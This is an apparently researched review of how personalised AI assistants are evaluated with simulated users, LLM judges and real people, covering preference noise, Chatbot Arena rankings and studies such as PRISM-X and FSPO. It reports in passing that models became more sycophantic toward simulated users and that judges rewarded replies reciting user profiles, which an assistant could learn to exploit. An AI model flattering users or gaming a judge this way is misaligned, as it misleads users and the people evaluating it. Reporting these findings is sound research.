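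The fault may lie mostly with the text measures. Participants didn't find replies with more numbers and names noticeably more factual, but they did find longer replies more factual. Chen and colleagues therefore used how highly other participants had rated the model behind each reply on the quality in question. The effect rose from 0.09 to 0.93 points, and it fell to about zero when they deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality. People who said they wanted factual answers did tend to favour models that others found factual.

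Even 0.93 points is small compared with the effect of length, which the survey didn't ask about. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others in the same conversation scored 5.6 points higher on average. Participants' concrete requests were a better guide here than their abstract priorities. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Human ratings therefore support a constructed profile that includes "wants shorter answers" more than one that lists "values factuality" and relies on an automatic text measure of factuality.

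People also differ from one another in lasting ways. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people place on length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17, in units adjusted for how widely each person's scores vary. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter replies. But these people are hard to identify. When Chen and colleagues randomly split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

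A median of six conversations is too few for this correlation to show whether participants had stable tastes. Chen and colleagues simulated participants with stable tastes of the size they had estimated, gave them the same number of conversations, and found correlations just as low, at 0.04 or less. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the amount of data, two separate estimates of a person's weight on length would correlate at 0.5 only if each drew on about 65 conversations, or about 130 in total. Chen and colleagues could separate the effect of short histories from that of unstable tastes only because the simulated participants were constructed users, whose weights were known.

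Short histories also limit how well a model can predict a person's preferences. A model trained on everyone's scores correctly predicted which of two replies a participant would score higher in 65.8% of pairs. Adding the most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model with no personal information raised it by 1.11. These results come from brief replies by 2023 models, which probably left less room for taste than replies from current systems do.

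### Rankings from a few dozen votes

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used more data per person. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Gârbacea and colleagues ranked up to 20 models for each of the 115 users in a public dataset who had voted at least 25 times, then compared these rankings with the one based on everybody's votes.

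Gârbacea and colleagues estimated the rankings in two ways. The Elo system starts all models at the same rating and slightly adjusts the ratings of the two models compared in each vote. The Bradley–Terry method finds the scores that make all of a user's votes most likely. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a model, and suggest that Bradley–Terry detects individual tastes that Elo smooths out.

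Bradley–Terry's near-zero correlation with the overall ranking more likely comes from having too few votes per user than from the votes being unrelated to that ranking. Elo used the same votes, and its correlation would also have been near zero if they were unrelated. In Bradley–Terry, a model that wins every comparison has an infinite best-fitting score, whether it beat strong models or weak ones. This happens often when a user has seen each model only a few times. Elo limits the problem because each vote changes a score only slightly.

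Even a correlation of 0.43 overstates how much users disagree. Suppose all 115 users had identical preferences and the models' true win rates were evenly spaced from 20% to 80%. The average user wrote 59 different prompts. If she voted once on each, she would see each model about six times, and the win rates in her votes would correlate with the true ones at roughly 0.7. For a user with the minimum of 25 votes, the correlation would be about 0.5. Sparse data could therefore account for most of the gap between the observed 0.43 and 1, though some of it may reflect real differences in taste.

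Gârbacea and colleagues give confidence intervals for the average over all users, but these don't show whether any one user's ranking would stay the same if that user voted again. One could check this by splitting each user's votes in half, ranking the models from each half and comparing the results. Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the ranking's *reliability*, which is the expected correlation between two rankings based on equally many votes from the same user. If the reliability were 0.36, an observed correlation of 0.43 would correspond to a true one of 0.43 / 0.6, or about 0.72.

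There is some evidence of real differences between users. A model given the topics and writing style of a user's prompts predicted her Elo ratings of AI models with 35% less error than a model that predicted the average for everyone. However, the test included only 18 users, and Gârbacea and colleagues used the same 18 to choose the model's design. Differences in topic also aren't quite the same as differences in taste. A user who asks only about history may rank the AI models differently because some of them answer history questions better.

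### Asking the same question again

The most direct way to measure noise is to ask people the same question more than once. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with choices between kidney patients described by eight features. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 questions. Six questions appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated questions.

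On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted. Someone who flipped a coin for each of six answers would depart from her majority answer about 34% of the time, so 20% is substantial inconsistency. The rate may be higher among ordinary users, because Keswani and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks.

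These rates put a ceiling on how accurate a system can be. The table treats repeated answers as independent.

| | Most consistent question | Least consistent question |
|---|---|---|
| A system that always gives the person's usual answer | 94% | 80% |
| The same person, answering again | 89% | 68% |

The person scores lower than the system because either of her two answers can be a slip. A constructed ordering that matched 75% of her answers to the hardest question would therefore score close to the maximum and higher than she does herself, while 75% on the easiest question would be a poor result. Disagreement with human answers doesn't by itself show that a constructed ordering is wrong, since the answers are noisy measurements of the person's preferences. Disagreement counts against the ordering when it matches her answers clearly less often than she matches them herself.

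Few datasets include the repeated judgements needed for this comparison, and the Reddit summaries that Dong and colleagues used have none. Asking a participant who rates 50 pairs to repeat ten of them would add only a fifth to the time.

### Whether there is a fixed preference to measure

Treating human answers as noisy measurements assumes that there is something stable to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that often there isn't. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the practice of training models on people's ratings.) They divide the answers people give into four types:

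- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative.
- A *constructed preference* is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. This is the psychologists' use of the word and has nothing to do with preferences that a researcher invents.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from the question rather than the person, such as when annotators understand "helpful" differently.
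- A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and across different wordings.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on six decades of research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their later answers to the same questions. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people may choose A over B and then put a higher price on B. A single ranking can't represent the second result, because which option ranks higher depends on how the experimenter asks.

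They also accept part of the argument for treating variation as noise. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of situations, a researcher can reasonably call this a weak preference for A. But the same 75% could come from an irrelevant influence, such as which option appears first, and averaging doesn't cancel out such errors. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also reverse some close verdicts, so only the reversals beyond that number are evidence of bias.

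The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues found evidence that some preferences change over time. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, and agreement between the models fell as the time between sessions increased. If preferences were fixed and people only made random errors, agreement would be the same after two days as after ten. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others varied without any clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues think a system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but it is often impossible to tell the two apart from a record of choices.

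A fixed ordering can also make a predictable person look erratic. For example, a user might rank salad ≻ soup ≻ burger on the 60% of days when she is trying to eat well, and reverse that ranking on the other 40%. A researcher who assigns her the first ordering will count 40% of her answers as mistakes, although she is consistent on any given day. An assistant that could tell which kind of day it was could predict every answer.

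Her choices also differ from ordinary noise. She picks salad over soup 60% of the time and soup over burger 60% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry rule predicts that she will pick salad over burger 69% of the time, but she does so only 60% of the time. Asking her several questions on each of several days would expose the pattern, and two orderings, each with a condition for when it applies, would describe her well. When a user answers at random because they have no view, no ordering is correct, and a tester should leave that question out of the score.

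## Whether results on constructed users hold for real people

Human preferences are noisier and less settled than constructed ones, but results from constructed users might still hold for people in any of three senses. A simulator might give the same answers as the person it imitates, simulators as a group might rank systems in the same order as people do, or a system trained on constructed users might serve real users better.

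Evidence for one of these claims does little to establish the others. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer assistant A to assistant B. A simulator that randomly assigns 60 votes to A and 40 to B gets the ranking and the margin right, but on average it matches only 52 of the people. Now suppose 52 people prefer A and 48 prefer B. A simulator that matches 95 of them but assigns five of A's supporters to B puts B ahead by 53 to 47. Training may not need either kind of match. The users that Barreto and colleagues built, with their tastes for vowels and alliteration, resemble nobody, but a system could still learn from them to take a user's past choices into account.

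### People and simulators built from their profiles

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested the first two claims by pairing people with simulators built from their own profiles. They invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, about two years after the original study. Each participant completed four trials, on a free topic, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each trial they talked to four versions of Meta's Llama side by side, without knowing which was which, and then ranked them:

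- **Base** is the ordinary model.
- **Prompting** has a description of the participant in its instructions.
- **Pooled** is fine-tuned on the preferences of PRISM's participants as a group.
- **Personal** is fine-tuned on the same data, but also learns a separate numerical code for each participant.

The simulator, GPT-4o, received the participant's demographics, values and self-written instructions for how a model should behave. In the *Sim-Judgement* condition, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the *Sim-Dynamic* condition, it saw only the instructions for choosing a topic, held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked them. Sim-Dynamic is closer to the normal use of simulators, since researchers seldom have the real conversations.

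Kirk and colleagues compared 1,855 pairs of rankings from 497 participants. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in reverse order. Four models form six pairs, so a simulator that orders four pairs correctly and two incorrectly scores (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33.

| Prediction of the participant's ranking | Favourite model correct | Average tau |
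|---|---|---|
| Random order | 25% | 0 |
| Sim-Dynamic | 32% | 0.11 |
| Same order for everyone (estimate) | about 33% | about 0.22 |
| Sim-Judgement | 40% | 0.22 |
| The participant's own ratings | 69% | 0.57 |

The last row compares each participant's ranking of the conversations with the scores out of 100 that they gave the same conversations. Both simulators beat chance but fall well short of participants' agreement with themselves.

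The middle row is an estimate from the published odds ratios. Relative to Base, the odds of coming first were 1.7 for Personal, 1.6 for Pooled and 0.8 for Prompting, which gives Personal about 1.7 / (1 + 1.7 + 1.6 + 0.8) = 33% of first places. Predicting the overall human order for every participant would therefore identify the favourite about as often as Sim-Dynamic did. If the same odds hold for every pair, it would also give a tau of about 0.22, twice Sim-Dynamic's and equal to Sim-Judgement's. This method can't replace a simulator, because a tester would need human data to know the overall order. But the comparison suggests that Sim-Dynamic's rankings contain little or no information about how participants differ.

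The participants' own ratings are a sensible ceiling for Sim-Judgement, which ranked the same conversations. They are less suitable for Sim-Dynamic, because even the participant might have ranked the models differently after talking about something else. A fairer ceiling for Sim-Dynamic would be how well a participant's ranking in one trial matches their rankings in the other three.

Out-of-date profiles are probably not the cause. When shown the instructions they had written in 2023, 92% of participants in Kirk and colleagues' study agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

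### The overall ranking and the close contest at the top

The simulators did much better on the second claim. Kirk and colleagues used each set of rankings to estimate the four models' overall strength, and the human and simulated estimates correlated at 0.99 for Sim-Judgement and 0.98 for Sim-Dynamic. Errors about individuals largely cancel over 1,855 trials, as they do in the example with 60 random votes. However, a correlation over only four models can easily be close to 1 when two of them are clearly better than the other two.

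Sim-Judgement also swapped the top two, putting Pooled ahead of Personal. This comparison matters most for personal fit because the two models differ only in whether they use data about the individual. Participants rated Personal only 1.5 points higher than Pooled on the 100-point scale, and the difference in how often each came first was not statistically significant. The simulators could identify the large differences between methods, but there is no sign that they could detect one this small.

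The human results are a warning about large gains on synthetic users. Personal beat Base by 5.8 points and Pooled beat it by 4.3, so about three quarters of the improvement needed no individual data at all. On Dong and colleagues' P-SOUPS data, by contrast, personalisation raised accuracy by 37 percentage points. The units differ, but a method that looks indispensable for users built to disagree may add little for people who mostly want similar things. (PRISM-X used small models, and the Pooled model may already pick up some individual tastes from the topics people raise.)

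### Simulated users in conversation

Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order of the models, so each position should have produced 25% of the favourites.

| | Model shown first ranked best | Model shown last ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24% | 29% |
| Sim-Judgement | 34% | 15% |
| Sim-Dynamic | 45% | 7% |

Shuffling removes this bias from the overall ranking but not from individual rankings. A tester who needs one user's ranking can have the simulator rank the same conversations in several orders and average the results. Length, by contrast, influenced people and simulators about equally.

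Simulated users also talked mostly about standard policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real people raised certain other subjects, including abortion and UK immigration. An automatic grader scored messages for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 10, and real people's messages averaged 7.3 while simulated users' averaged 2.3. Simulated users flattered the assistant more and often recited their profiles instead of letting their preferences show in their requests.

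The models responded differently to simulated users than to real people. Their replies to simulated users were more opinionated by 1.25 points on a ten-point scale, more specific by 0.85 and more sycophantic by 0.41. This matters for scoring because even if a simulator judged replies exactly as the person would, it would be judging replies that the person would not have received.

The differences can grow as a conversation continues. The model tended to flatter more in its next reply after a person became more flattering, but less after a simulated user did. A test with simulated users could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether an assistant panders over many turns. The simulated users in all these results were GPT-4o prompted with a written profile, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a widely used but fairly naive approach. Simulators trained on human conversations may do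 better.

### Learning from synthetic choices

The third claim concerns training. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on more than a million synthetic preferences. They wanted it to adapt to a new person from a handful of choices. For each synthetic user, the model was given a few pairs of answers labelled with the user's choices, then learned to favour whichever answer to a new question that user would prefer.

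The paper's headline win rates are 87% with synthetic users and 70% with people. These figures measure different things, so the 17-point difference doesn't show how much the win rate drops when real users replace synthetic ones.

| | Synthetic users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Film and book reviews, explanations for different education levels, general questions | General questions only |
| Who picks the winner | GPT-4o, with the user's description | The participant |
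| Opponent | The untuned model | The untuned model, or one fine-tuned on varied answers |
| Unstable choices | Removed if they changed with the order of the answers | Kept |

The 87% win rate for synthetic users is an average over tasks, some of which are much easier than general questions. On the simpler version of the explanation task, which has only five education levels, the win rate was 98%. The 70% for real people appears to be the average of two comparisons, 68.2% against the untuned model and 72.3% against the fine-tuned one. The most comparable figures are therefore 82.6% for synthetic users on general questions and 68.2% for real people, both against the untuned model.

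Even that 14-point gap doesn't measure how badly the training transferred. Removing the judge's unstable choices tends to remove close calls, which would otherwise pull the win rate towards 50%. People also choose inconsistently. If they reversed their usual choice 15% of the time, a true win rate of 82.6% would show up as about 73%. The human study also matched the answers for length, formatting and number of suggestions, so the trained model couldn't win on those grounds.

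Fifty people each labelled nine pairs of answers, then chose between the trained model's answer and a baseline's answer on 11 new questions. They clearly preferred the trained model's answers, so the synthetic training helped real users in this setting. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from personalization, because neither baseline used the participant's choices and the trained model may also have learned to write better answers in general. Showing participants some answers tailored to another participant would separate the two effects.

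Singh and colleagues attribute the transfer to two properties of the synthetic data. First, the data must be diverse, so that real users fall within the range the model has seen. They borrow this idea from robotics, where engineers train robots in many randomised simulations so that the real world resembles one more variation. To get diverse answers, they had a model list several viewpoints on a question, such as learning to cook from a video or from a class, and then generated an answer for each. With several models writing the answers, the average similarity between answers to the same question fell from 0.94 to 0.71.

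The data must also have structure, which means that each user's choices are consistent and users partly overlap. Many of the original descriptions were too thin to decide between two answers, so in those cases a model chose one at random and added a sentence to the description to justify it. For example, a user with no stated taste in food might become someone who likes vegan cooking, and later choices would be consistent with that. Repeated labels for the same pair were about as unpredictable as a 66 to 34 split before this step, and as a 97 to 3 split after it. The random choices also give users some traits that a stereotype wouldn't predict.

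The human study doesn't test either explanation, though both are plausible. Singh and colleagues show that their methods made the data more varied and consistent, and that more data raised the win rate with synthetic users. To show that either property caused the transfer to people, they would have to train a second model on less varied or less consistent data and test it with people too.

They also ran their method on PRISM's human ratings. It predicted 82.8% of held-out choices, compared with 61.7% for a model that pools everyone's preferences. This is surprisingly high, given how little Chen and colleagues gained on PRISM from personal information. One possible explanation is that the examples overlap with the test questions. An opening turn with four rated replies yields six pairs, so if some pairs are examples and others are test questions, the model will already have seen some of the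 winning replies. Splitting the data by conversation would rule this out.

### Learning from simulated conversations

A simulator can also supply the user's side of a conversation while an assistant learns by trial and error. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of the same small assistant this way, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' chatbot messages from WildChat, a public collection.

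In a study with 283 people, each participant worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants for at least five turns and chose the better reply at each turn.

| Comparison | Win rate for the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player, against the untrained assistant | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the untrained assistant | 58.1% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the one trained with the role-player | 57.3% |

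Training with the role-player produced no detectable benefit for people, even though the assistant's score in conversations with the role-player rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the same assistant scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. Testing an assistant with simulators that were not used in its training is therefore a cheap way to detect gains that may not carry over to people.

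Adding random persona descriptions to the role-player helped on WildBench, where language models score responses to real users' requests. The resulting assistant beat the untrained one 61% of the time, compared with 68% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. This comparison may favour the fine-tuned simulator, because WildBench's requests come from WildChat, the same source used to fine-tune it. Suh and colleagues did not test the persona version with people. A larger fine-tuned simulator improved results significantly, but a larger role-player did not.

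Role-playing failed here, but purely synthetic preferences seem to have worked for Singh and colleagues, possibly because their synthetic users only had to choose between two answers. A role-player has to write the user's whole side of the conversation, and an assistant that practises with polite, well-organised users may be unprepared for vague or impatient ones. Suh and colleagues also rewarded assistants for generally good help with the user's goal, not for serving a particular person's tastes. Their study shows that realistic behaviour in a simulator can matter for training, but it didn't test whether the simulator's preferences are right.

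### Simulated users with a task to finish

Two other comparisons of simulators with people use tasks such as solving a maths problem or returning an order. They measure how well simulators stand in for people in task conversations, not whether the simulators share anyone's personal preferences.

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine assistants for maths tutoring or writing a document. They then had GPT-4o play the users and a separate language model rate the assistants. These ratings matched the human ratings more closely when GPT-4o had detailed profiles of how each person wrote and what that person knew or wanted. The rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

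These correlations are between average simulated and human ratings for 27 groups of about 17 conversations each, such as one assistant's conversations about emails. Averaging removes much of the disagreement about single conversations. If simulated and human ratings agreed only about which groups did better, a correlation of 0.12 for single conversations would be enough to produce 0.70 for the groups. Dou and colleagues averaged by group to reduce this noise, which is reasonable for comparing assistants. But a group-level correlation of 0.70 does not mean the simulator can predict how satisfied a particular user will be.

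Their profiles also came from the conversations that the simulators then had to imitate, so a profile that records which mathematical concepts confused a student contains some information about how that session went. A stricter test would build the profile from one conversation and compare the simulator's replies with what the same person said in another.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria act as customers of a retail assistant. The instructions set each customer's goal, and a program checked whether the assistant made the right changes to the order database, so personal taste did not affect the score.

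The assistant succeeded 45% of the time with participants in the United States. With simulated users, its average over the same difficulty levels was 50% by design. These averages differ by 5 points, but the success rates within each difficulty level differed by 15 points on average. The assistant succeeded with 31% of people on tasks where it always failed with simulated users, and with 39% of people on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users.

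Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be a statistical artefact. Seshadri and colleagues assigned each task to a level by its success rate in five simulated runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time, so some tasks in the 0% group would probably have succeeded at least once in another five simulated runs. Measuring the simulated success rate on fresh runs would correct for this.

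The differences between groups of people are harder to dismiss, because everyone drew from the same set of tasks. In the United States, the average gap was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was 19 for those in India and 13 for speakers of Standard American English. The assistant's success rate also ranged from 67% to 76%, depending on which language model played the customer. A ranking of assistants based on one simulator may therefore hold for some groups of users but not others.

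### When judges agree with people

Like a simulator's choices, an LLM judge's scores are a substitute for human judgement. On Personalized RewardBench, a judge and people almost always agreed about which answer was better. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found a much weaker relationship between model and human judgements. They took attributes of real users from WildChat conversations and had five language models write personalised replies to new prompts. Three annotators and the same five models then compared each personalised reply with a generic one on a five-point scale.

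| Judge | Average rating (3 = no preference) | Correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Reward models trained on the human ratings reached only about 0.3 as well.

The two findings are compatible because each Personalized RewardBench pair contains one answer written to avoid the user's rubric, which makes the choice easy. Zhang and colleagues compare a generic reply with one meant to suit the user, and people found 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than the generic ones. A judge whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry rule will pick the better answer 98% of the time when the utility gap is 4, but only 57% of the time when it is 0.3.

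The human ratings are noisy too, with different annotators' ratings correlating at only 0.325. At that level of agreement, a fourth annotator's expected correlation with the average of the other three is about 0.44, and a perfect judge of their shared opinion would reach about 0.77. The best LLM judges are therefore only slightly worse than one additional person, although both are far below 0.77.

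Some of the judges' errors are systematic. Several of the open-weight judges gave higher scores to replies that explicitly mentioned a user attribute, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while people were nearly indifferent to such mentions. These phrases may make a reply look personalised without making it more useful. Models that used them more often in their own replies also tended to score them higher as judges. An assistant trained on such a judge's scores could learn to recite the user's profile.

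The annotators saw each user's attributes and judged what would suit that stranger, much as the LLM judges did. The low correlation shows that LLM judges often disagree with outside observers, but nobody asked the users themselves which replies they preferred.

### Profiles taken from real dialogue

Researchers can rely less on invented users by taking the profile from a real person's conversations and constructing only the parts of the test that the conversations don't supply. Real conversations contain the vague requests and changes of subject that simulators tend to leave out. They can also cover a wider range of people. Zhang and colleagues selected 5,000 WildChat users after filtering out near-identical ones, such as the many who only ask about code. The selected users' attributes varied more than those in any of three synthetic datasets. Without that selection, the real users varied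 less than those in two of the three.

The drawback of using real conversations is that the researcher has to infer the user's preferences instead of stipulating them. Annotators rejected or doubted a larger share of the attributes that a model extracted from real conversations than from synthetic ones, by about 22 percentage points. More than half of the doubtful attributes were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone is learning French. In other cases, the model mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user, for example by attributing to her the marketing experience of a character in a fictional cover letter.

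If an answer key included such attributes, assistants would lose points for not assuming them. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the human verdicts to flag unsupported attributes, then had the original model revise or remove them. In a trial with 250 attributes, this raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%. Because the annotators were not the users, the result shows that the conversations support the attributes, but not that the users would agree with them. Asking users to confirm their profiles would be better still where researchers can reach them.

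### Correcting simulated scores with a few human ones

A small number of human answers can also correct the average of a large number of simulated ones. Suppose simulators judge 10,000 replies from an assistant and say that 80% of them suit the user, which gives a simulated mean of 0.80. The researcher picks 200 of these cases at random and asks the real users for their own verdicts. In this paired sample, the human score minus the simulated score averages −0.12. The correction adds that gap to the simulated mean:

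corrected mean = 0.80 + (−0.12) = 0.68

Statisticians call the general method *prediction-powered inference*. It doesn't require the simulator to be accurate, because the paired sample measures the simulator's average error. But the simulator's accuracy determines whether the simulated answers save any work. The table gives 95% margins of error for three ways of estimating the same 0.68.

| Estimate | Cases where simulator and person disagree | Margin of error |
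|---|---|---|
| 200 human answers alone | – | ±0.065 |
| Corrected, weaker simulator | 28% | ±0.072 |
| Corrected, better simulator | 14% | ±0.050 |

With the weaker simulator, the researcher would get a more precise estimate by discarding the 10,000 simulated answers and averaging the 200 human ones. A refinement of the method avoids this loss of precision by giving the simulated answers less weight when they predict people poorly. With the better simulator, the corrected estimate is as precise as an average of roughly 340 human answers. How well a simulator predicts individuals therefore matters even to a researcher who only wants an average.

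The 200 people must be a random sample of the users the result is meant to describe. Suppose the simulated mean is 0.80 in both halves of the user population, but the gap is −0.05 for one half and −0.19 for the other, perhaps because the simulator handles the second half's dialect badly. The true means are then 0.75 and 0.61. The overall correction of −0.12 gives the correct average of 0.68, but not the correct mean for either half. Recruiting only from the first half would give an estimate of 0.75 for everyone.

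Each system also needs its own correction. If a second assistant has a simulated mean of 0.75 and a gap of only −0.02, its corrected mean is 0.73, above the first assistant's 0.68. This could easily happen if the first assistant recites users' profiles and the simulator gives it higher scores for doing so.

The correction fixes the average score but doesn't change how the simulator ranks replies for one person, because subtracting 0.12 from all of a user's simulated scores leaves their order the same. If the simulator ranks a detailed reply above a brief one and the user would choose the brief one, the corrected scores will still be wrong about her. We can find that mistake only from her own choices, and she may have to make some of them more than once.
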